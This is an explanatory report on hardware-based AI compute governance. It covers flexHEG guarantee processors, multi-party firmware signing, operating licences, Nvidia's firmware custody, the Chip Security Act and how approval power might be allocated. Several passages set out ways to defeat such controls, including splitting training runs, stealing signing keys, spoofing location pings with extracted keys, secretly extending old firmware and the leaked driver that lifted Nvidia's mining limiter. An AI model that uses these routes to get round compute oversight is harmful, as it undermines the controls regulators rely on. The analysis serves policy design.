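# Who may change the governance rules on AI chips, and how tamper resistance is argued for and tested

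## Rules on AI chips and the problem of changing them

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of machine learning, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, much faster than an ordinary processor. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and developers of the most capable AI models link many thousands of them in data centres for a single training run. Only a few firms, in a few countries, can make such chips, so several groups of researchers have proposed governing AI by putting rules on the chips themselves.

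A ruleset is the set of rules that a chip's security processor enforces on what the chip may compute. It might cap the size of a training run, tie the chip to a location, or require safety tests partway through a large run. The rules would be written as firmware, the code that runs on a device's own components and controls how they work at a low level.

The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, an add-on to an AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. A guarantee processor sits between the chip and the rest of the data centre, monitors what goes in and out, and can enforce a ruleset. It is small enough for outsiders to audit. A secure enclosure, a physical casing around the chip and the guarantee processor, reveals or responds to attempts to reach the hardware inside.

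Suppose a company runs a data centre with 100,000 chips of this kind, and their ruleset stops any training run at 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications, abbreviated FLOP). If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a round figure chosen for illustration, a run using all of them reaches the cap after about 29 days. Five approvers (parties whose digital signatures count towards accepting a rule change) have received a request to change the cap.

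### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Their approval has to reach the chips in a form the chips can check. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. It should be infeasible to find two files with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file.

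A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer publishes the public key, keeps the private key secret, and uses the private key to compute a signature over a file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the file. Forging a signature without the private key should be infeasible. A valid signature shows that someone used that private key on exactly this file, but not who that person was or whether they understood what they were signing.

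*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) combines hashing and signatures in short pseudocode for k-of-n approval, under which a device accepts a change once at least k of n named approvers have signed it. In the example, n is five. The device hashes the new firmware and checks each signature against the signer's public key, skipping signers who are not on its stored list and repeat signatures from the same signer. It accepts the update once k signatures have passed. Because the signatures cover the hash of the whole file, an approver's signature on firmware with a cap of 10^27 is not valid for firmware with a cap of 10^28.

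In attestation, a chip hashes the firmware it is running and uses its own private key to sign a statement containing that hash and its identity. A remote inspector can then compare the hash with that of the approved ruleset. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of Google, which already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Attestation is reliable only if the key stays secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign false statements.

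### Why the rules have to change

The firmware that counts operations will have bugs, like other firmware. Fixing the cap at the factory and allowing no changes would be simpler, but then nobody could patch those bugs, and they would remain on all 100,000 chips.

The rule itself may also turn out to be badly designed. A company could evade the cap by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, each starting from the saved result of the last. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that the chips accept large amounts of outside data only with an auditor's explanation or after a long delay. With a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations. The right delay depends on how quickly the field moves, which is hard to know when the chip leaves the factory.

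The number of operations in a training run is a proxy for what the finished model can do, and new kinds of AI can make that proxy less reliable. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had achieved impressive results by using more computation when answering, and that it was unclear how far this would shift computing away from training. A cap on training runs does not limit that computation. New evidence about risk can also be a reason to loosen the rules, for example if researchers learn that some model designs are much safer than others. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the same proposal, argues more generally that nobody can predict which rules a developing technology will need, and that revisable rules can keep outdated or overly blunt regulation from accumulating.

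The chips need a way to accept new rules, and whoever controls it can also send a ruleset that removes the cap or shuts the chips down. This is the problem of custody, meaning who holds the power to change a ruleset. In practice, that is whoever holds the signing keys, which on most of today's devices is the manufacturer alone. The interim report acknowledged the worry that users might later have to install arbitrarily restrictive rules. Chip buyers already have a similar fear. Sharma's *'Kill switch'*, a column in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, describes remote disabling as a new risk to national sovereignty, though it also says there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to having disabled chips in the field over an export violation.

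### Three requirements

Different requests about the cap bring out different things that a scheme has to get right.

Suppose the company wants a cap of 10^27 and the approvers have refused. The company owns the chips, keeps them in its own building and can hire a laboratory to tamper with them. The system must block any unauthorised change, whether the company tries forged signatures, stolen keys or physical interference with the chip while it checks a signature.

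**Authorised changes must take effect.** Suppose the approvers have agreed to lower the cap to 10^25. The company can defeat the change by keeping the update off its chips. Petrie and Aarne's solution is an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down. Each licence specifies the lowest firmware version it is valid for, so a chip with the old ruleset is eventually left without a valid licence. If licences last three months, the company can ignore the new cap for up to three months, long enough for its data centre to finish three more runs at the old one. Shorter licences reduce this delay, but the operator must renew them more often. The chip also needs a trustworthy clock, or a counter of its own working cycles, to detect when a licence has expired.

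**Approvers must not be able to abuse their power**, for example by setting the cap at zero for a company whose government has annoyed them. Requiring signatures from several parties with different interests helps. The interim report also proposed a permanent baseline ruleset, such as a limit on how many chips may work together, to which any owner could always return. Petrie and Aarne concede a drawback, which is that if someone finds a security flaw in the permanent baseline, nobody can patch it without the users' cooperation. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should permit, because a generous one leaves little for the other rules to govern and a strict one gives owners little protection.

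These requirements conflict, because each additional signature makes an abusive change harder but also slows an urgent repair. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a case in which one state secretly finds a flaw that unlocks its own chips in bulk, then withholds its signature from any change to the rules, leaving it the only state not bound by them. They think even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to many key states.

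### Reporting and refusing

What a scheme needs depends on whether the chip verifies compliance with its rules or enforces them. In verification, the owner uses the chip's reports to make claims that someone else can check, for instance that no run in this data centre has passed 10^26 operations. In enforcement, the chip stops a run at the cap whatever the owner wants. CNAS made the same distinction in 2024 between verification and operating licences. FlexHEG hardware could do either verification or enforcement.

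If the chips only report, an owner who declines an update does no great harm to the scheme. The attestation shows which ruleset the chip is running, so the refusal is visible, and voluntary updates are enough. Abuse is less of a danger too. Aarne and Petrie argue that verification gives governments no new means of directly restricting anyone, because the owner knows what it is disclosing and can decline. (A government can of course punish the owner for declining, but it could do that before.)

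*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that launched the proposal, bases its case for enforcement on the argument that penalties after an AI catastrophe would be moot if the consequences were far-reaching enough. Enforced rules also stay in place when a state changes its mind, because no single state can rewrite them. However, a chip can only enforce rules about what it can measure. It cannot distinguish a defender searching for software flaws to repair from an attacker searching for flaws to exploit, because the computation looks identical.

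Aarne and Petrie tentatively argue that enforced rules would make an international agreement less stable than verification would. When a party breaks an agreement based on verification, the others can respond at once by dropping their own restraint, so the violator gains little. Under enforced rules, the violator has prepared its escape in secret, while the others are still bound and must work out how to free their own chips. They allow one exception, where breaking the rules for a few hours would bring catastrophe or a decisive advantage, which they did not find particularly plausible in 2025. Their reasoning looks sound for the cap in the example, because a run that takes 29 days to reach the limit gives inspectors with daily reports plenty of time to notice it beforehand. It is weaker for rules about what people do with a finished model, where the harm may take an afternoon.

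### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong the protection must be also depends on the kind of cheating expected. In security work, an adversary is anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company. The prospect of discovery deters a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to get away with it, but does not deter an overt one.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish three likely kinds of adversary. A company under domestic regulation would cheat covertly, and because employees may reveal the secret, it would probably tell only a few of them, though dozens of people at Volkswagen took part in the modifications that let its cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. A state that has agreed only to verification would also cheat covertly, since open refusal would leave nothing to verify, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the work. A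 state that decides to break an enforced treaty openly could use thousands. Against covert cheating, tamper-evident hardware, on which an intrusion leaves traces an inspector can find, may be enough. Against overt cheating, the hardware has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it detects the intrusion and immediately erases its keys or disables the chip.

The number of chips a cheat must alter matters as much as the motive. If the company in the example secretly opened 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and removed the cap, those chips alone would need nearly eight years at the assumed speed to perform 10^26 operations, starting from zero. To break this rule by physical tampering, the company would have to alter tens of thousands of chips, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide from an inspector who opens racks at random. A rule that keeps a trained model from leaving the chips is much easier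 to break, because one compromised chip may be enough to leak the model.

This calculation does not hold for attacks on the update channel. A company that steals enough signing keys, or finds a flaw in how the chips check signatures, can lift the cap on all 100,000 chips without opening any of them. Security engineers call it a class break when one successful attack compromises every device of the same design. The power to change the rules is therefore likely to be the most valuable target in the scheme.

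### From policy paper to prototype

*Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS published in January 2024, was written mainly with American export controls in mind. It argued that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. It proposed adding a hardened security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where required, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

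The flexHEG memo, which followed in August 2024, proposed giving several authorities, rather than one, the power to set rules. Nobody, however sophisticated, should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware. The memo promised compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report of the same month added k-of-n signing and mentioned that a proof of concept was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. It was not meant to satisfy all the security requirements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists an expected $4.1 million in grants, including $1,229,000 for the engineering firm Amodo Design and $461,000 for TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware.

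The concept came from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose original version was stricter than later ones. The chip would enforce its rules entirely by itself, report to nobody, contain no software bugs and withstand any physical attack. The software requirement was more realistic than it sounds. In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, davidad points to a project by the American defence research agency DARPA which showed in the 2010s that programmers can produce systems free of exploitable bugs. Above all, the ruleset would limit future rulesets, so that no later update could turn the chips into surveillance tools.

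In their three-part flexHEG report of April 2025, Petrie and colleagues largely gave up on having the chip itself block abusive updates, at least for early versions. Engineers would have to define "backdoor" or "kill switch" in a formal language and enforce the definition in a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Petrie and colleagues judged this most likely infeasible for now, and they doubted that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit that power. If the chip cannot recognise an abusive rule, protection against abuse depends mostly on who the approvers are and how many of them must agree.

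By late 2026 flexHEG appears to have remained a design with partial prototypes, one of which infers what a chip is doing from precise measurements of its power use. In June 2025 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". *Technical Options* had called for deployment at scale by 2027, but its own estimates made that difficult for the most secure version, which the manufacturer builds into the chip. It estimated that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones at the frontier. Even if a manufacturer had begun in April 2025, that would be the end of 2028 at the earliest. It expected add-on parts or firmware changes to be quicker, taking two to four years if integration went smoothly.

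*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) lists on-chip mechanisms and tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions. It
instead proposes recording fingerprints of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, partly because rival states would find it difficult to trust any single processor. This design can supply evidence for verification, but it does not prevent a chip from doing anything.

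Chipmakers are bringing some of the physical protection to market for other purposes. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports on a family of AMD chips for defence systems, networking and industry. The chips have a second layer of silicon that detects attacks from behind and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. These are not data-centre accelerators, and AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. It expects to ship the first samples in the second half of 2027.

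## Who can change the controls on today's AI chips

On the AI accelerators now running in data centres, only the company that designed the chip has the power to change its rules. The operator decides only whether and when to install the updates that company has signed. FlexHEG would spread the power to change the rules among several approvers.

### The manufacturer signs and the operator installs

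A modern GPU contains thousands of units that do arithmetic, along with several small processors that start the chip, manage it and handle its encryption keys. Each of these small processors runs its own firmware. Nvidia says its H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has a root of trust on the chip, meaning hardware and fixed code that the device must trust first and that checks everything loaded later. The H100 then goes through secure boot, a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature.

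*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, describes the order in which a GPU's firmware is checked. A separate security chip on the motherboard and fixed code inside the GPU both check the firmware of the GPU's first internal processor. That processor checks the second processor's firmware, which comes with the driver (the software through which a computer uses its GPU). The second processor then starts a third, which handles encryption. In the H100's confidential computing mode, which shields a customer's data from whoever runs the machine, the GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so owners cannot load versions they have written themselves, even improved ones.

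The server's operator, not Nvidia, installs the updates. According to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, a guide for its H100 and H200 servers, the operator loads the new firmware and then has to reset the affected parts or cut their power, in some cases by unplugging every power supply. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* describes a single command that updates all the components on the tray holding the GPUs. To issue it, a person needs only the address, user name and password of the server's management controller, a small computer for running the server remotely.

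An operator can therefore stay on old firmware for as long as it likes, but once it updates, it cannot always go back. In its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Nvidia warns customers who use its confidential computing features that it does not support going back from version 1.8.0 or later of one firmware package to version 1.7.1 or earlier. Some devices enforce such a limit with rollback protection, which uses a stored version number to block a return to older firmware.

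Many AI developers rent their chips from a cloud company, which chooses the firmware version because it, and normally not the renter, has a login for the management controller. Large cloud companies also control parts of the server around the GPU. Google, for example, designed its own security chip, Titan, to check the firmware that starts its servers. A renter can do little more than request the GPU's attestation and refuse to send data if the firmware is not what it expected.

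Suppose Nvidia had written the training cap from the earlier example into firmware of this kind. The company with 100,000 chips could not sign a version without the cap, and the scheme depends on that. But if Nvidia lowered the cap, the company could keep the old firmware indefinitely, since today's chips work without updates. And if Nvidia signed a version with a cap of zero, the chips would accept it just as they would a bug fix. Only contracts, the law and Nvidia's interest in keeping its customers would protect against that.

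### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia once enforced a usage rule on its own chips for commercial reasons. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. In February, Nvidia announced that a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would run at about half speed when mining Ethereum, a currency popular with GPU owners. It offered miners a separate line of products. The driver slowed the card when it detected characteristic features of Ethereum's mining algorithm. A company spokesman said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

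The card went on sale on 25 February. In mid-March, Nvidia released a test version of its driver for developers that contained internal code lifting the limit in some configurations. The company said it had included the code by accident and withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The handshake accepted the driver because it came from Nvidia, so no one had to forge a signature or open a chip to lift the limit.

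From May, Nvidia shipped newly made cards with a revised limiter and extended the limit to other models. The change did not affect cards already sold, whose owners could keep the leaked driver. In August an independent mining program recovered about 70% of full speed on the limited cards. In February 2022 intruders who had stolen internal Nvidia files, including certificates for signing software, demanded that the company remove the limiter. In May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining, released software that ran the limited cards at full speed, just over 14 months after the first card went on sale. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limit soon afterwards.

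The RTX 3060 limiter is weak evidence about how well hardware can resist attack by a laboratory. The card was a consumer product, Nvidia wanted to steer sales more than to stop a determined opponent, and miners first got round the limit without having to attack anything. The limiter also had to detect one kind of computation among many, which is harder than counting operations towards a cap.

The case is better evidence about custody. One company wrote the rule, wrote the software that enforced it and approved each release. A single mistake in that process disabled the rule on cards whose signature checks were working properly. Requiring a second signature would have helped only if the second signer had tested the driver for this fault, and a busy approver might sign a routine release, such as a developer driver for a gaming card, without much testing.

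### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States may soon require by law that exported AI chips carry a governance mechanism. The law would aim to catch smugglers and would not limit what the chips compute. Since 2022, the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to ensure that covered chips had location verification.

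Later drafts were looser. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version dated 28 June 2026 that allows one year. By then the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips going abroad, so that someone can reliably check whether they have been diverted to a prohibited destination. The mechanism need not be on the chip. The text allows:

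- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company or another that the Secretary considers reliable (the text calls these "attestations", but they are statements by a company and not by a chip);
- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip, using secure software or firmware;
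- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

The Secretary chooses among these after consulting the public and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The requirements may differ by region and company, so one buyer might face yearly inspections while another has to answer pings. The Secretary may also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and may waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much and certain other conditions hold.

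The duty applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It apparently would not cover a chip already in its foreign owner's data centre until that chip moved or changed hands. Chips in the United States are exempt, so the act would not affect a company that kept all 100,000 of its chips there.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised the version that a House committee approved in March. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that an owner with notice of a visit can move incriminating equipment first. The objection also applies to the June text, which has the same wording. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to report any evidence of tampering and any chips whose location the mechanism could not confirm, but under the June text the rule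 "may" include one.

Neither Commerce nor anyone else receives a signing key under the June text, or a right to approve firmware. Nor does the text order anyone to install a means of disabling or reprogramming chips. Its rules of construction state that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. (Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.)

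That wording does not forbid a kill switch. A statute may leave an official free to do something it does not direct, and the same list preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers under export control law. A kill switch would fit awkwardly into the act's initial requirement, which is about showing where a chip is, but the later provisions leave more room for one. Within two years, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary must assess possible enhancements, including methods to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use", and may then require any that seem appropriate. The assessment must also estimate what it would cost to defeat each method at scale.

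If Commerce chose pings, Nvidia would probably write and sign the code for its own chips, as it does now. Under the act, Nvidia would keep its signing keys, but Commerce would have some say over what Nvidia must sign.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By November it was in the Senate's version. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

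Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed gave it on 3 December and that the bill had changed little. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill.

### The dispute over tracking and kill switches

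The bill's sponsors argue that existing enforcement is not keeping up. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that John Moolenaar, a cosponsor who chairs the House's select committee on China, thinks China's AI capabilities still depend heavily on American technology and illicit purchases. He argues that better tracking would therefore protect an advantage the United States already has. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also backs the bill, wants every chip that leaves the country tagged.

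In ping-based verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with a message that only its own key could have signed, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip over fibre of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look more distant, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed, at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year would be very small compared with the value of the chips.

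Industry groups doubted that the requirement was practical. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, and other trade bodies asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Another objection is that foreign buyers who suspect surveillance may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and the United States would then lose both the sales and the ability to track the chips.

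Nvidia, a member of the association, apparently disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill and a physicist by training. Foster recalled that the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

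Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it is less certain that tracking can catch smugglers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the original feature as optional software that customers install themselves. Nvidia can require a known cloud company to install it as a condition of sale, but a smuggler who has bought chips through a shell company has no reason to comply.

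The most careful comparison of methods is a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged five kinds of method, from video inspections to satellite positioning, by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise nevertheless told Tavenner that ping-based checks have serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

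A chip that does not answer a ping may be in China, or it may be switched off in a warehouse in Malaysia, so someone has to check in person. Pings also share the weakness of attestation, because a smuggler with the chip's extracted key could answer from an approved building while the chip was elsewhere.

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Nvidia replied in early August that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and should not contain any. It argued that such a built-in control is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile states will eventually find, and cited the Clipper chip, an American government encryption scheme of the 1990s. It accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner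 chooses them.

Nvidia's argument is strong against a secret control that works with a single key, since one theft or one flaw would open every chip. It is weaker against a documented control that needs several independent signatures, although a flaw in the code that checks those signatures could still open every chip. Nvidia's own mining limiter also complicates its position. The limiter was not secret and did not turn anything off, but it restricted use in a way that owners had not chosen and could not undo by changing a setting.

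As Transformer pointed out, neither the act nor delay-based location checks require a kill switch. That does not fully answer Beijing, because Nvidia's statement, even if entirely true, describes the chips only as they were in August 2025. A company that can sign new firmware can add a kill switch later, and most customers cannot inspect what an update does. A Chinese buyer's protection is that the operator decides whether to install the update. But refusing updates means going without security fixes, and perhaps without the newer drivers that new software needs.

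Foster's next proposal would remove some of this protection. The congressman told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, verified before a chip could connect. If the chip itself checked the licence, this would be an operating licence, and the issuer could stop the chip by declining to renew it.

### When a government orders the key holder to sign

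A company that holds signing keys is subject to the laws of the countries where it operates, and a government may try to use those laws to get the signature it wants. The best-known attempt involved a locked iPhone that the FBI recovered after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. One of the couple had used the phone for work. It might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it would run only system software that Apple had signed.

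On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software for that one phone that would remove the automatic erasure and the delays between guesses. The order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their authority. Apple refused. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never given courts such a power, that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech, and that many more requests would follow.

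The Justice Department answered that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards. In a footnote to a later filing, prosecutors raised the alternative of Apple handing over its source code and signing key so that the FBI could do the work itself.

American courts never settled whether they can make a company sign software against its will. On 29 February, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a request in a drug case for Apple's help with another phone. On 28 March, the government dropped the San Bernardino case because an outside party had helped it get into the phone.

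A government might be able to compel a chipmaker more easily than the FBI could compel Apple. The FBI had to rely on a general statute from the eighteenth century, but Nvidia needs export licences to sell its most advanced chips in many countries, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to those licences. An order to a chipmaker could also cover every chip of a given design, whereas the order to Apple concerned a single phone.

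In another respect it would be harder, because the FBI already had the phone and needed only Apple's signature. A government that compelled Nvidia to sign hostile firmware for a data centre abroad would not have the chips, so the operator would still have to install the update, either knowingly or because it looked routine. Operating licences largely remove this obstacle, since the government could order the company to stop renewing them.

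Both kinds of order work because a single company holds the keys. If a change or renewal required signatures from approvers in several countries, a government would have to get some of those signatures from people outside its courts' jurisdiction.

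## Choosing who must approve a rule change

Spreading the signing keys across several countries makes it harder for any one government to order a change, but it also lets more parties refuse one. Anyone setting up a scheme has to decide who the approvers are and how many of them must sign. Technical work tends not to address these choices. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties through hardware, covers only the technical mechanisms, not the institutions that would enforce the rules. The most detailed discussion of the choices is in an appendix to Aarne and Petrie's report on international uses of flexHEG.

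### Who can force a change and who can block one

The table compares five ways to allocate the power to approve a rule change. It assumes that chips stop working when their rules expire. Without expiry, an owner could also block a change by not installing it, as on today's chips.

| Who must sign | Who can force a change | Who can block one | Who can be overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's owner | The owner | The owner | Everyone else, including regulators |
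| The manufacturer | The manufacturer, or a government that can compel it | The manufacturer | Owners and all other governments |
| One government | That government | That government | Owners, the manufacturer and all other governments |
| All of a few states | Only all of them together | Any one of them | No approver, but every state outside the group |
| k of n voters | Any k of them | Any n − k + 1 of them | Any group of up to n − k voters, and everyone without a vote |

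Letting owners choose the rules for their own chips can still be useful. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner puts a rule on its own chips for a fixed period and cannot remove it early. The company with 100,000 chips might bind them to a cap of 10^26 operations for six months if a rival did the same, and each could verify the other's commitment. They could take turns binding some of their chips, so that neither had to commit all of them first. If both promised to renew well before the period ended, a failure to renew would give the other side some warning. Owners can bind only their own chips, so this approach creates little power to abuse, but it cannot restrict an owner who does not want a rule.

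If a single government holds the power, it matters a great deal whether the chips are its own. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare who could issue operating licences. A state that licenses its own chips while its rivals watch can leave the agreement and keep the chips running. If a rival issues the licences, the state has much to lose by leaving, but the rival gains arbitrary control over the state's hardware. States might still accept this if it were mutual, as they accept mutual vulnerability in nuclear deterrence.

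Requiring signatures from all of a few major states gives each of them a veto and other states no say. If computing power decided membership, the group would probably be very small. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Gomes, who writes from the standpoint of countries with almost no computing power, wants a multilateral body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Aarne and Petrie make a more modest suggestion to let a bloc of smaller states act as one approver. That would give those states a reason to join, although a small state could still be outvoted within its bloc.

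In a voting system, states could have different numbers of votes, and even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. A coalition of states with enough votes could write a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival, or threaten to do so until a leading developer shares its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to insist on enough votes to block changes on its own, which would in effect make it an approver with a veto. The one exception they see is a state that cannot tell whether it will end up in the majority or the minority, which may accept the risk of being outvoted because it might equally want to outvote someone else.

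### Unanimous changes with an expiry date

Aarne and Petrie start from a configuration they consider simple and likely to work, in which the approvers are a small set of major states or groups of states. The factory loads the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor, which accepts new firmware only if every approver has signed it. Each update has its own expiry date, for example after three months, and a chip whose firmware has expired locks down or falls back on a more restrictive ruleset. A smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the firmware already in use.

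Expiry makes everyone adopt new rules at about the same time. If owners could update whenever they liked, a state could wait until the others had installed a stricter ruleset and then be the only one still able to break it. Aarne and Petrie suggest an expiry period of perhaps a month for the first versions, whose bugs will need quick fixes, and a longer one once the firmware is stable. The period might have to be shortened again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. This scheme depends on chips that enforce the expiry date themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes licences enforced in hardware as still needing research and development, and licensing that relies on reports to a regulator as possible now.

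Requiring unanimity favours the rules already in force. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations and four of five approvers want to lower it to 10^25. If the fifth is less worried about the risk and refuses, the cap stays at 10^26. The least cautious approver therefore decides whether the rules are tightened, and in a larger group that approver is likely to be less cautious still. When the proposal is to loosen the rules, the most cautious approver decides.

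### Hostages and secret extensions

Without extensions, if the fifth approver still refused to sign on the day the old firmware expired, every chip in the scheme would lock down, including the company's 100,000. The fifth approver could use that threat to extract concessions unrelated to the cap. Its position would be even stronger if it had secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips, because they would keep running while everyone else's stopped.

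Extensions solve this hostage problem by keeping the old rules in force while the approvers argue. In the simplest version, an extension needs only one signature, but that makes another kind of cheating possible. Suppose new evidence of danger leads all five approvers to sign an update lowering the cap to 10^25. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old firmware and keeps using that firmware in some of its data centres. The chips there have a valid extension and cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

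One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension, but this brings back the hostage problem. If an extension needs e of n signatures, e conspirators can pass one secretly, and n − e + 1 refusals can block an honest one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With five approvers, the most even choice is to require three signatures, so that abuse takes three conspirators and blocking takes three refusals. With three approvers, it is to require two signatures, but any two approvers can then make demands of the third.

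Remote attestation would reveal a data centre still running the old firmware, as long as rollback protection stopped the operator from showing inspectors the new version and then reinstalling the old one. It would not help with chips that a state reported lost in transit but had moved to a secret site.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and would not sign anything that conflicted with an earlier signature. They leave the details to further research. Petrie and Aarne note that an approver can prove it signed an update by showing the signature, but to prove it did not sign one, it would probably need evidence from every device that holds its key, and a single hidden copy of the key would defeat the arrangement.

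The same trade-off applies to operating licences for individual companies. If a licence from any one of five states is enough, all five must refuse before a company's chips stop, which protects well against political pressure. But each state can then license its own companies even if the other four object. Harack and colleagues mention a very hypothetical alternative to all-or-nothing refusals, in which a licence also sets how fast the hardware may run. States could then put pressure on each other in small steps.

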